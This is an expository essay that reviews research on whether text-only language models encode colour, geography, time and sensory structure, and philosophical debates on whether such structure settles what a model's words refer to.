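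## What do models trained only on text know about colour, space and the senses?

For some properties, researchers can check a text-only model's accuracy against independent measurements, rather than against another model that could also be wrong. Psychologists have measured how different two colours look to people, and maps record where cities are. If a model's vectors match these measurements, the model must have got accurate information about colour or geography from text.

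### How a probe works

The usual method is probing, which means fitting a simple formula that turns a model's vectors into a known quantity. To probe for latitude, a researcher collects the model's vectors for thousands of place names and looks for weights w and a constant b such that

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

where a₁ to aₙ are the entries of a place's vector. The researcher chooses the weights that give the smallest squared errors on some of the places, usually with a penalty on large weights, and then tests the formula on the rest. The language model itself stays the same. The result is an R², where 1 again means perfect predictions.

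A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it predicts text. The probe may also supply the structure it seems to find. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) explain in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* how this could happen with maps. Suppose a model's vectors record only which country a place is in, with a separate entry for each country. A probe that gave the entry for France a weight of 46 and the entry for Kenya a weight of 0 would put every French town at 46 degrees north and every Kenyan town on the equator. The map would look good, but the information that France is north of Kenya would come from the latitudes used to fit the probe, not from the model.

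### Colour words and perceived colour

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared language models' vectors for colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The positions came from a study in which 51 people named 330 coloured chips. The position of "red" was the average position of the chips that people called red. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learn by filling in hidden words or spotting replaced ones, not by predicting the next token. To get a vector for each of the 18 most common colour words, they put the word in 366 simple sentences of the form "I have a red skirt" and averaged the resulting vectors.

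They first compared the words with the colours using RSA, which needs no fitted formula. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. Both scores were statistically significant, and shuffling the colours removed the correlation. But fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words around it, also scored 0.23. The match was mostly coarse. Both BERT and CIELAB place violet near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but their orderings within such groups don't consistently match. Larger versions of BERT scored higher, from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest.

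Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from word vectors to CIELAB. It explained far more of the variation in colour than one fitted to shuffled colours, with a difference of more than 0.7 for both BERT and fastText. The method may account for a lot of this result, which looks much stronger than the RSA scores. The vector for each chip was an average of the vectors for the names people gave it, weighted by how many people chose each name. A chip that half of them called blue and half called green therefore got a vector midway between those for the two words. A linear map could do well even if the 18 words had arbitrary vectors, because sighted people's choice of names already places the chip between blue and green. Shuffling the colours also breaks the link between the chosen names and the colours, so the control doesn't rule out this explanation.

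Huh and colleagues avoided a fitted linear map for a related reason. With only 20 colour words, such a map distorts distances and overfits easily. They instead arranged the words in three dimensions to preserve the distances between their vectors, then aligned the arrangement with CIELAB using only rotation, flipping, shifting and rescaling. They treated the colours of nearby pixels in the same way. The rough match with perceived colour they reported for both text and photographs therefore does not depend on a fitted linear map, but they showed it only as a picture and gave no score.

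The match between colour arrangements derived from pixels and from text is the closest thing to a real example of the PMI argument, but it doesn't follow from that argument. In the argument's idealized world, both sets of statistics count the same events. Here they count different events, so it is surprising that they produce similar arrangements. Nearby pixels tend to have similar colours because light and shade vary gradually across a surface, while writers have other reasons for using "pink" and "purple" in similar sentences.

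Abdou and colleagues also found that colour words matched perceived colour less well if they often occurred in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better if they described many different nouns. Sentences such as "The banana is yellow" gave no measurable advantage, although Merrill and colleagues thought such assertions could reveal meaning. Warm colours matched better than cool ones, perhaps because people communicate about them more efficiently. Objects that people want to point out are more often red or yellow, while backgrounds are more often blue or green.

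In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick argues that if grounded and ungrounded models have the same representations, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question at hand. In a preliminary test of this kind, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between the text-only models and two early models trained on both images and text. This is weak evidence that images add nothing, because their method barely separates BERT from fastText and so may also miss the effect of images.

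### Learning a domain from a few examples

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model can use its knowledge of how words relate to one another. They put examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Each direction example was a grid of zeros containing a single 1, followed by a word such as "right" or "northeast". Each colour example was an RGB code (the amounts of red, green and blue) followed by a colour name. In the harder version, the prompt covered only part of the domain. It might give examples of north, east and northeast, then end with a grid whose correct label was "southwest".

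Tables of colour names and RGB codes are common on the web, so a model might answer from memory. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick repeated the tests in rotated worlds. If the examples call east "north", then the right name for west is "south", and a model that repeats the usual answer from memory will be wrong. In a third condition they assigned the names at random, which destroys the relations that a rotation preserves. The table gives the percentage of right answers from GPT-3, the largest model they tested.

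| Test | Guessing within the domain | True world | Rotated worlds | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words like "left", new grids | 16 | 45 | 44 | 16 |
| Compass directions, new grids | 13 | 43 | 46 | 18 |
| Words like "left", not in the examples | 16 | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions, not in the examples | 13 | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours, from an untaught region | 0 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, and much worse with random names. Memorized facts can't explain its success in the rotated worlds, so it must have used the relations among the words. When the examples swapped "left" and "right", it filled in the other directions just as accurately. It had learned from text how the words relate, and the examples determined which side was which. The four GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on the directions.

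Even GPT-3 was wrong most of the time, although the scoring was lenient enough to count "red" as a right answer for "deep tuscan red". But many of its mistakes were reasonable, such as "wine" for "dark red". On average, its answers were 96 units from the right colour in RGB space, compared with 175 for colour names chosen at random.

The experiment supports the expectation, shared by Huh and colleagues, that a text-only model needs only a few examples to connect a whole set of words to something new. However, the grids and colour codes were also text. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a model may be able to handle colours this simple with only a rough sense of which numbers are close together, which it can get from text. A photograph contains much more detail than the three numbers in a colour code.

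### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of text-only models that predict the next token. They gave the models 39,585 place names, one at a time, and probed the vector at the last token of each name. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for the latitude and longitude of these places, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. It was 0.84 for the death years of 37,539 historical figures and 0.75 for the dates of newspaper headlines. Larger models gave better results, but more complex probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

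Text contains many of these facts outright. Encyclopedias list the coordinates of cities, and biographies usually give dates of birth and death. The probe never received the answers for its test items, but they may well have appeared in the language model's training data. A high R² is therefore compatible with a memorized list, so researchers need further tests to show that a model has something more like a map.

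In one such test, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data and then used the probe to predict its location. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were nearer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. If the model had recorded only separate country labels, the probe should have done no better than chance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model could also record larger regions, such as "Scandinavia", without arranging them on a map.

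They also tested whether a model uses the information the probe finds. In the smallest Llama-2 model, one neuron's activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a sentence that named a work and ended "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron's activity at various values. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted for all three works they tried. This is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe can provide, but it covers only one neuron and release dates, not the map.

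Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of the probing result depends on using a large language model. He fitted the same kind of probe to static vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. In one version, the vector for a name was the average of the vectors for its words. In another, each Wikipedia article had its own vector, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas had different vectors. The table covers places and people that have both kinds of vector.

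| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error | R², year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

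Word averages explain about half of the variation, although no network has processed the name. The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come close to Llama-2 on dates, but the comparison unfairly favours them because a language model has to identify the place or person from the name alone. Despite the matching R², Pythia's typical error for places is half that of the article vectors.

A high R² requires little more than getting the country right. Assigning every place the average position of its country gives an R² of at least 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, even Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude). No set of vectors ordered people meaningfully within a century. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average. This is a harder test than leaving out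 one country, because that country's neighbours remain in the training data.

He also looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names in a particular part of the world. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to American universities such as Purdue. Southern names were closer to "dengue". A probe could use such differences in vocabulary to estimate roughly where a place is.

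Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone can't distinguish a model of the world from associations among words. He doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world, and he didn't test anything larger than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. His results weaken the case that a large network builds a detailed map, but they support the view that text contains geographical information, because a simple record of which words occur together is enough to recover a rough map. We should expect this if the PMI argument is right.

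### Why word statistics contain a calendar

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such simple statistics produce maps and timelines. They start from an observation about text, that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The same idea works with four seasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarity of a season is 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The following vectors have exactly these dot products:

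| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 0) |
| Summer | (0, 1) |
| Autumn | (−1, 0) |
| Winter | (0, −1) |

The four vectors lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the table of similarities contains no dates. Karkada and colleagues prove that whenever similarity depends only on separation in time, and time wraps around as it does in a year, the main directions of the vectors are the cosine and sine of the time of year. Further directions add smaller waves of higher frequency. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The vectors for American states vary gradually across the map. Because the main directions vary slowly with time or position, a linear probe can estimate a rough date or location from them. The proofs cover word vectors, but the researchers found similar shapes inside large language models.

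In their most informative experiment, they deleted every count of two months occurring together from the statistics of English Wikipedia and built new vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has another common meaning). Seasonal words preserved the order, because "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August". Number words, which have no season, could not preserve it. A text-only model therefore doesn't need sentences that list the months in order, and the objection that text already contains the facts is weaker here than for coordinates.

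Some of these patterns can also be found without fitting a probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones and ranked other texts along the resulting line. They report that this put US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate chronological order. Because the method fits no weights, it is unlikely to have created the order itself, but speeches from different years also mention different wars and crises, so the order may again come from vocabulary.

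Maps recovered from text also reflect what people write. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, found that linguistic information accounts for specific distortions in how college-age adults judge geography. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh that found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. The method works on invented places as well as real ones, so a recovered map is only as accurate as the text it came from.

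### Smell, touch, movement and pain

Colour and geography are favourable cases, since people have many words for colours and write a lot about places. Psychologists study a wider range of features by asking people to rate, for example, how strongly they experience a concept through hearing or touch, or by moving their hands. In 2025 Xu and colleagues asked language models for such ratings. According to Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, the models matched people best on features that involve neither the senses nor movement. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see such comparisons as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and actions.

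The gap could exist because text contains too little about sensation, or because models have the information but don't use it when they rate words. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) mentions a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' ratings of other words. That favours the second explanation, but, as with a probe, the extra training may have supplied part of what was missing, because the human ratings come from people with senses. The improvement therefore doesn't show that newer models have narrowed the gap by reading more text.

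Models look better on other kinds of judgement. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Du and colleagues asked people, ChatGPT-3.5 and a model that also processes images to pick the odd one out from sets of objects, drawn from 1,854 objects. The dimensions behind the models' choices resembled those behind people's choices and included perceptual ones, such as having a fine-grained pattern. But category alone is often enough to find the odd one out, as with a hammer among fruit, so a model could do well on this task and still do badly on ratings of touch.

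Smell is a harder case, because most people have few words for it. But Ramidi and Scharp also report that chemically similar molecules tend to get similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program could use a molecule's chemistry to predict which descriptions people would give it, scoring about 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Descriptions of smells therefore preserve some chemical structure, which a text-only model could in principle learn.

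Barenholtz also applied his comparison with static vectors to pain. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported that 25 language models distinguish sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from sentences about fear, sadness and other states. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, averages of static word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, and counting keywords scored 0.73. The static vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71 at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences, which all the language models could do. The language models therefore capture more than the vocabulary of pain, but vocabulary alone is enough for much of the result. The result is evidence about how people write about pain and doesn't show that a model feels any.

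### Asking a model to imagine seeing

Wang and colleagues tested whether a prompt can bring out sensory information that a model doesn't otherwise use. They asked text-only Qwen3 models to imagine either seeing or hearing what a caption described. The model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its vectors over those tokens. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare these averages with vectors from DINOv2, a vision model, and BEATs, a model trained only on sounds.

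When the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, was asked to imagine seeing, its agreement with the vision model rose and its agreement with the sound model fell. Asking it to imagine hearing had the opposite effect. The instruction worked only if the model went on to write something. When its vectors came from the prompt alone, adding the instruction reduced agreement.

One caption is just "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without a sensory instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard species from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to imagine seeing the dish, the model described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours became other foods, such as spaghetti with pulled pork. This grouping is closer to how a vision model groups the photographs.

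Further tests showed that the descriptions had to fit the scene. Agreement fell when the researchers replaced the sensory words in the continuations with neutral ones, and when they added ten random visual words to each caption. With the matching instruction, agreement with the vision and sound models was higher for larger language models. Longer continuations increased agreement until the text drifted away from the caption. At 256 tokens, either instruction improved agreement with both models, perhaps because things with a typical sound, such as a barking dog, also have a typical look.

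The prompt gets the model to write out what the things in a caption usually look like, but it can't tell the model what is in a particular photograph. This has much the same effect as a longer caption, and Huh and colleagues had already found that longer captions raise agreement. The experiment shows that some of this visual detail comes from the language model and not from the person who wrote the caption. It also suggests that scores based on a single reading of a caption underestimate what a model has learned about appearances. But the samples contained about a thousand items, so the improvement may be confined to coarse structure.

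Wang and colleagues had a vision model caption a set of images, then asked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model yes-or-no questions about them. Telling Qwen3 to imagine seeing the scene had a small practical benefit, raising its accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent over 2,334 questions. The instruction did not help with questions that depended on calculation or translation.

### Colour knowledge without sight

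Like text-only models, people born blind have to learn about colour without seeing it. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies that contradict Locke and Hume's view that such people could not acquire coherent knowledge of colours. Saysani and colleagues (2018) found that people born blind have a striking understanding of which colours are similar. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2020) found that they share much of sighted people's understanding of the colours of objects. Since people born blind can't have learned this by looking, language is the most likely source of much of it.

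The comparison with blind people supports the view that language carries the structure of colour, and it makes the results for text-only models less surprising. But blind people also learn about objects through their other senses, while a text-only model has to learn about them from text. Someone who has held a banana, smelled it and felt it soften knows what kind of thing "yellow" is supposed to describe. They can work out that bananas probably share a colour because they are the same kind of fruit, and they can ask a sighted friend whether that is true.

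Blind people also encounter far fewer words than language models are trained on. If they learn as much about colour as the models do, they may be relying on their other senses, on conversation or on better reasoning. Their success therefore shows that sight isn't necessary for knowing how colours relate to one another, but not that a system with no senses could learn this from the same amount of language.

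## Does a shared structure settle what words refer to?

Suppose that language models and vision models shared the same structure, down to the distances between individual items. The vector for "coconut" would then have the same position among a language model's vectors as the vectors for pictures of coconuts have among a vision model's. Some philosophers think that such a match would defeat Bender and Koller's octopus argument that a learner given only text can't know what any word refers to. Others hold that no structure, however detailed, determines what a word refers to.

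### Can the octopus find the mapping?

Søgaard has answered the octopus argument directly. He thinks that a system can probably learn what words refer to from raw text, and his case has three premises:

- To learn what a word refers to, a system has to connect its vector for the word to a representation of the thing. It doesn't also need awareness or social interaction.
- People tend to use words together when they encounter the things together, so the vectors for words come to have the same structure as the perceived world.
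- When two structures match, a system can find the mapping between them without paired examples.

Søgaard imagines a radio tuned to a talk station and fitted with a pattern-finding program and a one-pixel camera. The program learns from the talk that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in different ones. If its arrangement of colour words matches the arrangement of colours from the camera, it can pair each word with its colour without anyone ever naming a colour for it. He allows one exception, where the colour words all lie equally far apart on a sphere.

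His own experiment supports the second premise more than the third. He fitted a linear map between a vision model and a language model on a few image-word pairs, then applied it to new images. In 68 per cent of cases, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates. Because he used pairs, the result doesn't show that a system could do without them. A later study from his group, *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, found that language models partially converge with vision models, and less so for words with several meanings. Blind matching tests the third premise. So far it works for broad categories and kinds of scene, but not reliably for single images.

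Ramidi and Scharp also think the evidence of alignment undermines the octopus story, and they describe how the octopus might learn what the words refer to. With a camera, it could compute vectors for its own images, then try transformations between these and the vectors it has derived from the islanders' messages until it found one that fits. If it already knew what its image vectors referred to, it would now know what the islanders' words refer to, and it could even produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one.

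If the structures match, this answers Bender and Koller's example of a model trained on text and unlinked photographs. But the octopus in their original story has no camera. Giving it one supplies the contact with the world that they say it lacks, and assuming it knows what its images are about takes reference for granted. Søgaard's proposal also needs more than a text-only model. His radio has a camera, and *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) describes the proposal as an AI system that matches a language model's vectors for words to a vision model's vectors for objects.

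### Newman's objection and Putnam's

Philosophers had already discussed a similar problem about physics. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world, not of what the things in it are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if we knew only the structure, we would know almost nothing about the physical world.

The table for "cat", "kitten" and "truck" shows why. Take any three other things, such as the Moon, a spoon and Napoleon, and give them the same numbers. Let the Moon and the spoon be 0.96 "similar", like "cat" and "kitten", the Moon and Napoleon 0.28, and the spoon and Napoleon 0. This similarity is absurd, but in logic a relation is just a list of which things stand in it, so it exists as much as any other. The same recipe works for a structure of any size. If R is the relation among the original items,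 and f pairs each item with a different member of the new set, define

R*(f(x), f(y)) = R(x, y)

The new set then has the same structure as the old one. So if we know only that things in the world stand in some relation with a given structure, all we know about them is that there are enough of them to form that structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

Huh and colleagues claim that the kernel matches a specific relation, how often events occur together. That claim could be false, so Newman's objection doesn't make the Platonic Representation Hypothesis trivial. The objection does apply to the further idea that the kernel alone determines what it is about. A table of numbers doesn't specify whether its entries stand for rates of occurring together or for the invented relation between the Moon and the spoon.

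In 1980 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used mathematical logic to raise the same difficulty for reference, and a year later he published a simpler version, the permutation argument. Suppose Rex is a dog. We can reinterpret English by swapping Rex and the Moon, so that "Rex" refers to the Moon, "the Moon" refers to Rex, and "dog" applies to the Moon and to every dog except Rex. "Rex is a dog" is still true. If we adjust all the other words in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. Someone who knew the truth value of every English sentence, which is far more than any language model learns, could not tell from this whether "Rex" refers to a dog or to the Moon.

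The same thing happens in the three-event weather table, without any contrived interpretations. Swapping rain and wind leaves every PMI value unchanged, so the diarist's word "rain" fits the photographer's picture of wind as well as it fits the picture of rain.

### Would a larger structure help?

The weather table is very small and unusually regular, and a slight change removes its symmetry. If the share of true pairs is 0.22 for rain with rain and 0.18 for wind with wind, instead of 0.20 each, their PMI values become 0.59 and 0.63, and only one matching of words to pictures fits. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that almost all large random networks have no symmetry. A vocabulary of a hundred thousand words, each with its own pattern of similarities to the others, may well have very little symmetry.

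Some real domains are symmetrical, though. The four seasons lie on a circle, and if we move every name on by one season, the similarities stay the same. If we also allow the order to be reversed, eight ways of assigning the names fit equally well. Søgaard's exception for equidistant colour words is too narrow, because the seasons are not all equally far apart. Words such as "ski" would help to identify winter, but the mirror-image Earth shows that the symmetry between left and right extends to the whole of language. Matches between real models are also only approximate, so a wrong mapping can fit better than the right one, as it did for medical scans.

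Removing the symmetry also leaves Newman's problem unsolved. A bakery could sell one kind of bread at a time, rye, wheat or oat, with the breads following one another at the same frequencies as rain, wind and sun in the altered table. The diary's kernel would fit this bakery as well as it fits the weather. Without the symmetry, we can tell which word refers to rain if we already know that the diary is about the weather, but we can't learn from the kernel that the diary is about the weather.

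### Natural properties

In the 1980s David Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that some properties and relations are better candidates than others for what words refer to. Some properties, such as having a certain mass, group together things that really resemble one another. Lewis called these properties natural, and he thought naturalness came in degrees. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which Ramidi and Scharp also discuss, names a very unnatural property. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald that anyone has ever described was also grue, so past usage alone can't tell us which property "green" refers to. On Lewis's view it refers to being green because the correct interpretation is the one that assigns words the most natural properties while still fitting how people use them. This also rules out the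 interpretation on which "dog" applies to the Moon.

Experiments that match text with images have a comparable restriction, because they use a vision model's existing kernel rather than a similarity invented to suit the language model. A good match is therefore a real discovery. Naturalness still can't exclude the bakery, because bread is as natural a subject as the weather and the relation is the same in both cases. But no bakery will match an entire vocabulary by accident, so vocabulary size and naturalness together may leave only one plausible interpretation in most cases.

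This is the best reply for someone who wants structure to determine reference, but it means that structure alone is not enough. How natural a property is depends on the world, and a kernel doesn't record it. The reply also works less well for words like "dragon", which refers to nothing, and "hot", which may refer to something about people's experience.

### Finding a mapping and having one

Even if only one mapping fits, it may be available only to an observer. When researchers match captions to photographs without pairs, their program computes the rotation that aligns the two, and the language model never uses it. Whether someone can recover a mapping is also a different question from whether the symbols refer. A scientist can work out past rainfall from the widths of tree rings, but the rings don't refer to rain as the word "rain" does. Clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece referred to sheep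 and oil for more than three thousand years before Michael Ventris deciphered their script, Linear B, in 1952.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structural match can ground what a model represents only if the model exploits it. The model's processing has to respond to the relations among its vectors, and its success at some task has to depend on how well those relations match the things outside the model.

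Two things can share a structure without one representing the other. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some pattern in the surroundings. The shades represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Distances between states of a frog's brain might also match the distances between asteroids in a far galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its states, the asteroids don't explain how the frog catches flies. Rats provide a positive example, because some of their neurons fire at particular places and the links between these neurons mirror the layout of the places. Rats may use the links to plan routes, which succeed only if the links match the real layout.

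Williams cites an experiment on language models by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted the vector that a model adds internally when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it while the model was processing other countries. "China" then led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but its successes suggest that the model uses a relation among its vectors. It is less clear whether the model succeeds because this relation matches the one between countries and their capitals, or because it matches how often people write certain pairs of names together. Since these statistics also resemble the world, the vectors could match the world only because they match the text.

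### Reference through other people's use

If structure can't settle whether the diary is about the weather or the bakery, the obvious alternative is that the diary's history settles it. The word "rain" in the diary refers to rain because the diarist was looking at the weather when writing it.

Ramidi and Scharp's positive account also depends on history. They suggest that a language model's words have meaning because people's experience of the world causes the patterns of words in its training text. For example, if two people look at the same dog, and one photographs it while the other describes it, the dog is a cause of both the photograph and the description. Ramidi and Scharp present this account as a sketch, and say that the patterns must be "caused in the right way". That qualification matters because rainfall also causes the pattern of tree rings, but the rings don't refer to rainfall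 as words do.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop a historical answer in more detail. Suppose that ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke may have read nothing else about Peano, so that his only substantive belief about him is actually true of Gödel. He still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

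This applies externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Saul Kripke and Putnam developed it in the 1970s. In Putnam's best-known example, a planet called Twin Earth is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about what they call "water", yet the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there. A language model trained on Twin Earth's books from that period could have the same kernel as one trained on ours, but on this view its word "water" would refer to XYZ. The same reasoning settles which side "left" refers to in a model trained on books from the mirror-image Earth.

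Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The strings in a model's training data are words that people have used to refer to things, and the model doesn't need access to that history for its own words to inherit it, any more than Luke does. The important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words. They think its ordinary-looking conversation counts in favour of this, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. They also imagine Izzy, a person isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, who learns to communicate through a text screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But we may accept this because Izzy is human and asks to be let out, so we assume he has wishes and intentions, which critics deny that language models have.

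*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this objection. According to Kripke, someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. If Luke buys a parrot and names it "Peano", he got the name from the same community but now uses it for the parrot. Another version of the paper, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, adds that many expressions have several possible interpretations, and only the speaker's intentions and other attitudes determine which is correct.

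Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention can't be very demanding, since children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether a language model can have even this minimal intention. They also mention an argument by Lederman and Mahowald that avoids the question. On this argument, a model's words refer even though the model doesn't belong to our community, because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible.

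Mandelkern and Linzen's argument concerns the words a model produces, not whether the model itself refers to anything by them. A photocopied encyclopedia contains words that refer to coconuts, although nothing in the photocopier represents coconuts. The historical account could therefore be right about a model's words even if none of the model's vectors represents anything outside text. The account also gives no role to shared structure. Luke refers to Peano even though his information about Peano is almost entirely wrong, and a model with a very inaccurate kernel could likewise use words that refer just as well as an accurate model's.

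### Reference through selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory concerns the vectors themselves and requires both a causal link and a history of selection. In the 2026 version of their paper, selection must have given an internal state the function of carrying information about the thing it refers to. Neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both conditions, because edges make them fire and evolution favoured them for detecting edges. These neurons misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there, and any theory of reference has to allow for such mistakes.

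Text-only models can meet the first condition through other people, just as most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any. Pure text prediction has difficulty with the second condition. Williams asks us to suppose that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard yet. A model that completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" gives a false answer, but next-token training would reward it, because that training selects for correctly predicting what people write, whether or not it is true.

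In exceptional cases, prediction alone may be enough, because the best way to predict the text is to track the thing it describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest this, more tentatively, for narrow domains such as board games. A model trained only to predict legal moves can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, because those positions determine which moves are legal. In the first version of their paper, they also proposed that a prompt can give a model a temporary function of this kind, for example by asking it to match colour words to their correct codes.

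Something similar could happen with capitals. A model might start from the actual capital of a country and then adjust its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Williams proposes testing this by altering the model's vectors to match either the true pairs (Australia with Canberra) or the pairs that are more common in text (perhaps Australia with Sydney), and seeing which change makes its predictions better. Chen and colleagues have done part of this test. When they pushed two models' internal vectors away from a city's true latitude and longitude, the models became much worse at naming its country. But they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing word statistics, and they scored the answers for truth, although these models had learned only to predict text.

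Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes it easier to argue that a model's words refer. If people reward true answers, training preserves the internal states that help produce them because those states carry information about the world. Williams draws the same distinction between training on prediction and training on human feedback, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also holds that training can meet the selection condition.

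*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees, concluding that a model's vectors represent word statistics after text prediction, and that later training shifts them only towards representing what people believe. If all the raters thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward the model for saying so. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the related worry that people can change the training text and ratings however they like, so nothing guarantees a connection to the world.

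The same objection could be made about children, which may show that it is too strong. A child whose teachers were all wrong about Australia would learn their mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that the child's words refer to the teachers' beliefs. As long as raters check their facts, they often reward an answer because it is true. Developers can also reward a model for writing programs that run correctly, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but only some subjects allow this kind of check.

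*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) identifies a harder requirement for selection theorists, who have to show that a model has functions directed at particular things in the world. Rewarding truthful answers may give the whole model the function of being truthful, but it doesn't follow that one of its vectors has the function of carrying information about coconuts. Experiments that intervene on single vectors could help to show that a vector has such a function.

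Selection theories also have a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Suppose a computer fault happened to produce a file identical to a trained model's parameters. The copy would have the same kernel and give the same answers as the trained model, but according to these theories its vectors would refer to nothing, because no selection process had produced them.

### What each theory implies

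| Theory | What makes something refer | Model trained only to predict text | Model also trained on ratings of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure alone | A matching structure | Nothing in particular, since too many things match | The same |
| Structure and naturalness | The best match among natural properties | Often, unless another natural domain fits equally well | The same |
| Sensory grounding | A link through the senses and action | No | No |
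| Speakers' intentions | An intention to refer | Only if the model can have such intentions | The same |
| Causal history | A chain of use leading back to the thing | Yes, if the model belongs to the community that uses the word | The same |
| Selection | A function of carrying information about the thing | Doubtful in general, more plausible for board games | Yes, if the ratings select for truth and give particular vectors the right functions |

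Conceptual role theory is missing from the table because it explains meaning without requiring reference.

The convergence experiments are directly relevant only to the first two rows, and the first gives no definite referent, however good the match is. Under the selection theory, a match can suggest which internal states to test, but researchers still have to show that the model uses those states and that training selected them for what they track. Training only on text prediction is the best way to isolate what a model can learn from language, but under the selection theory it also gives the weakest reason to think that the model's vectors refer to the world.

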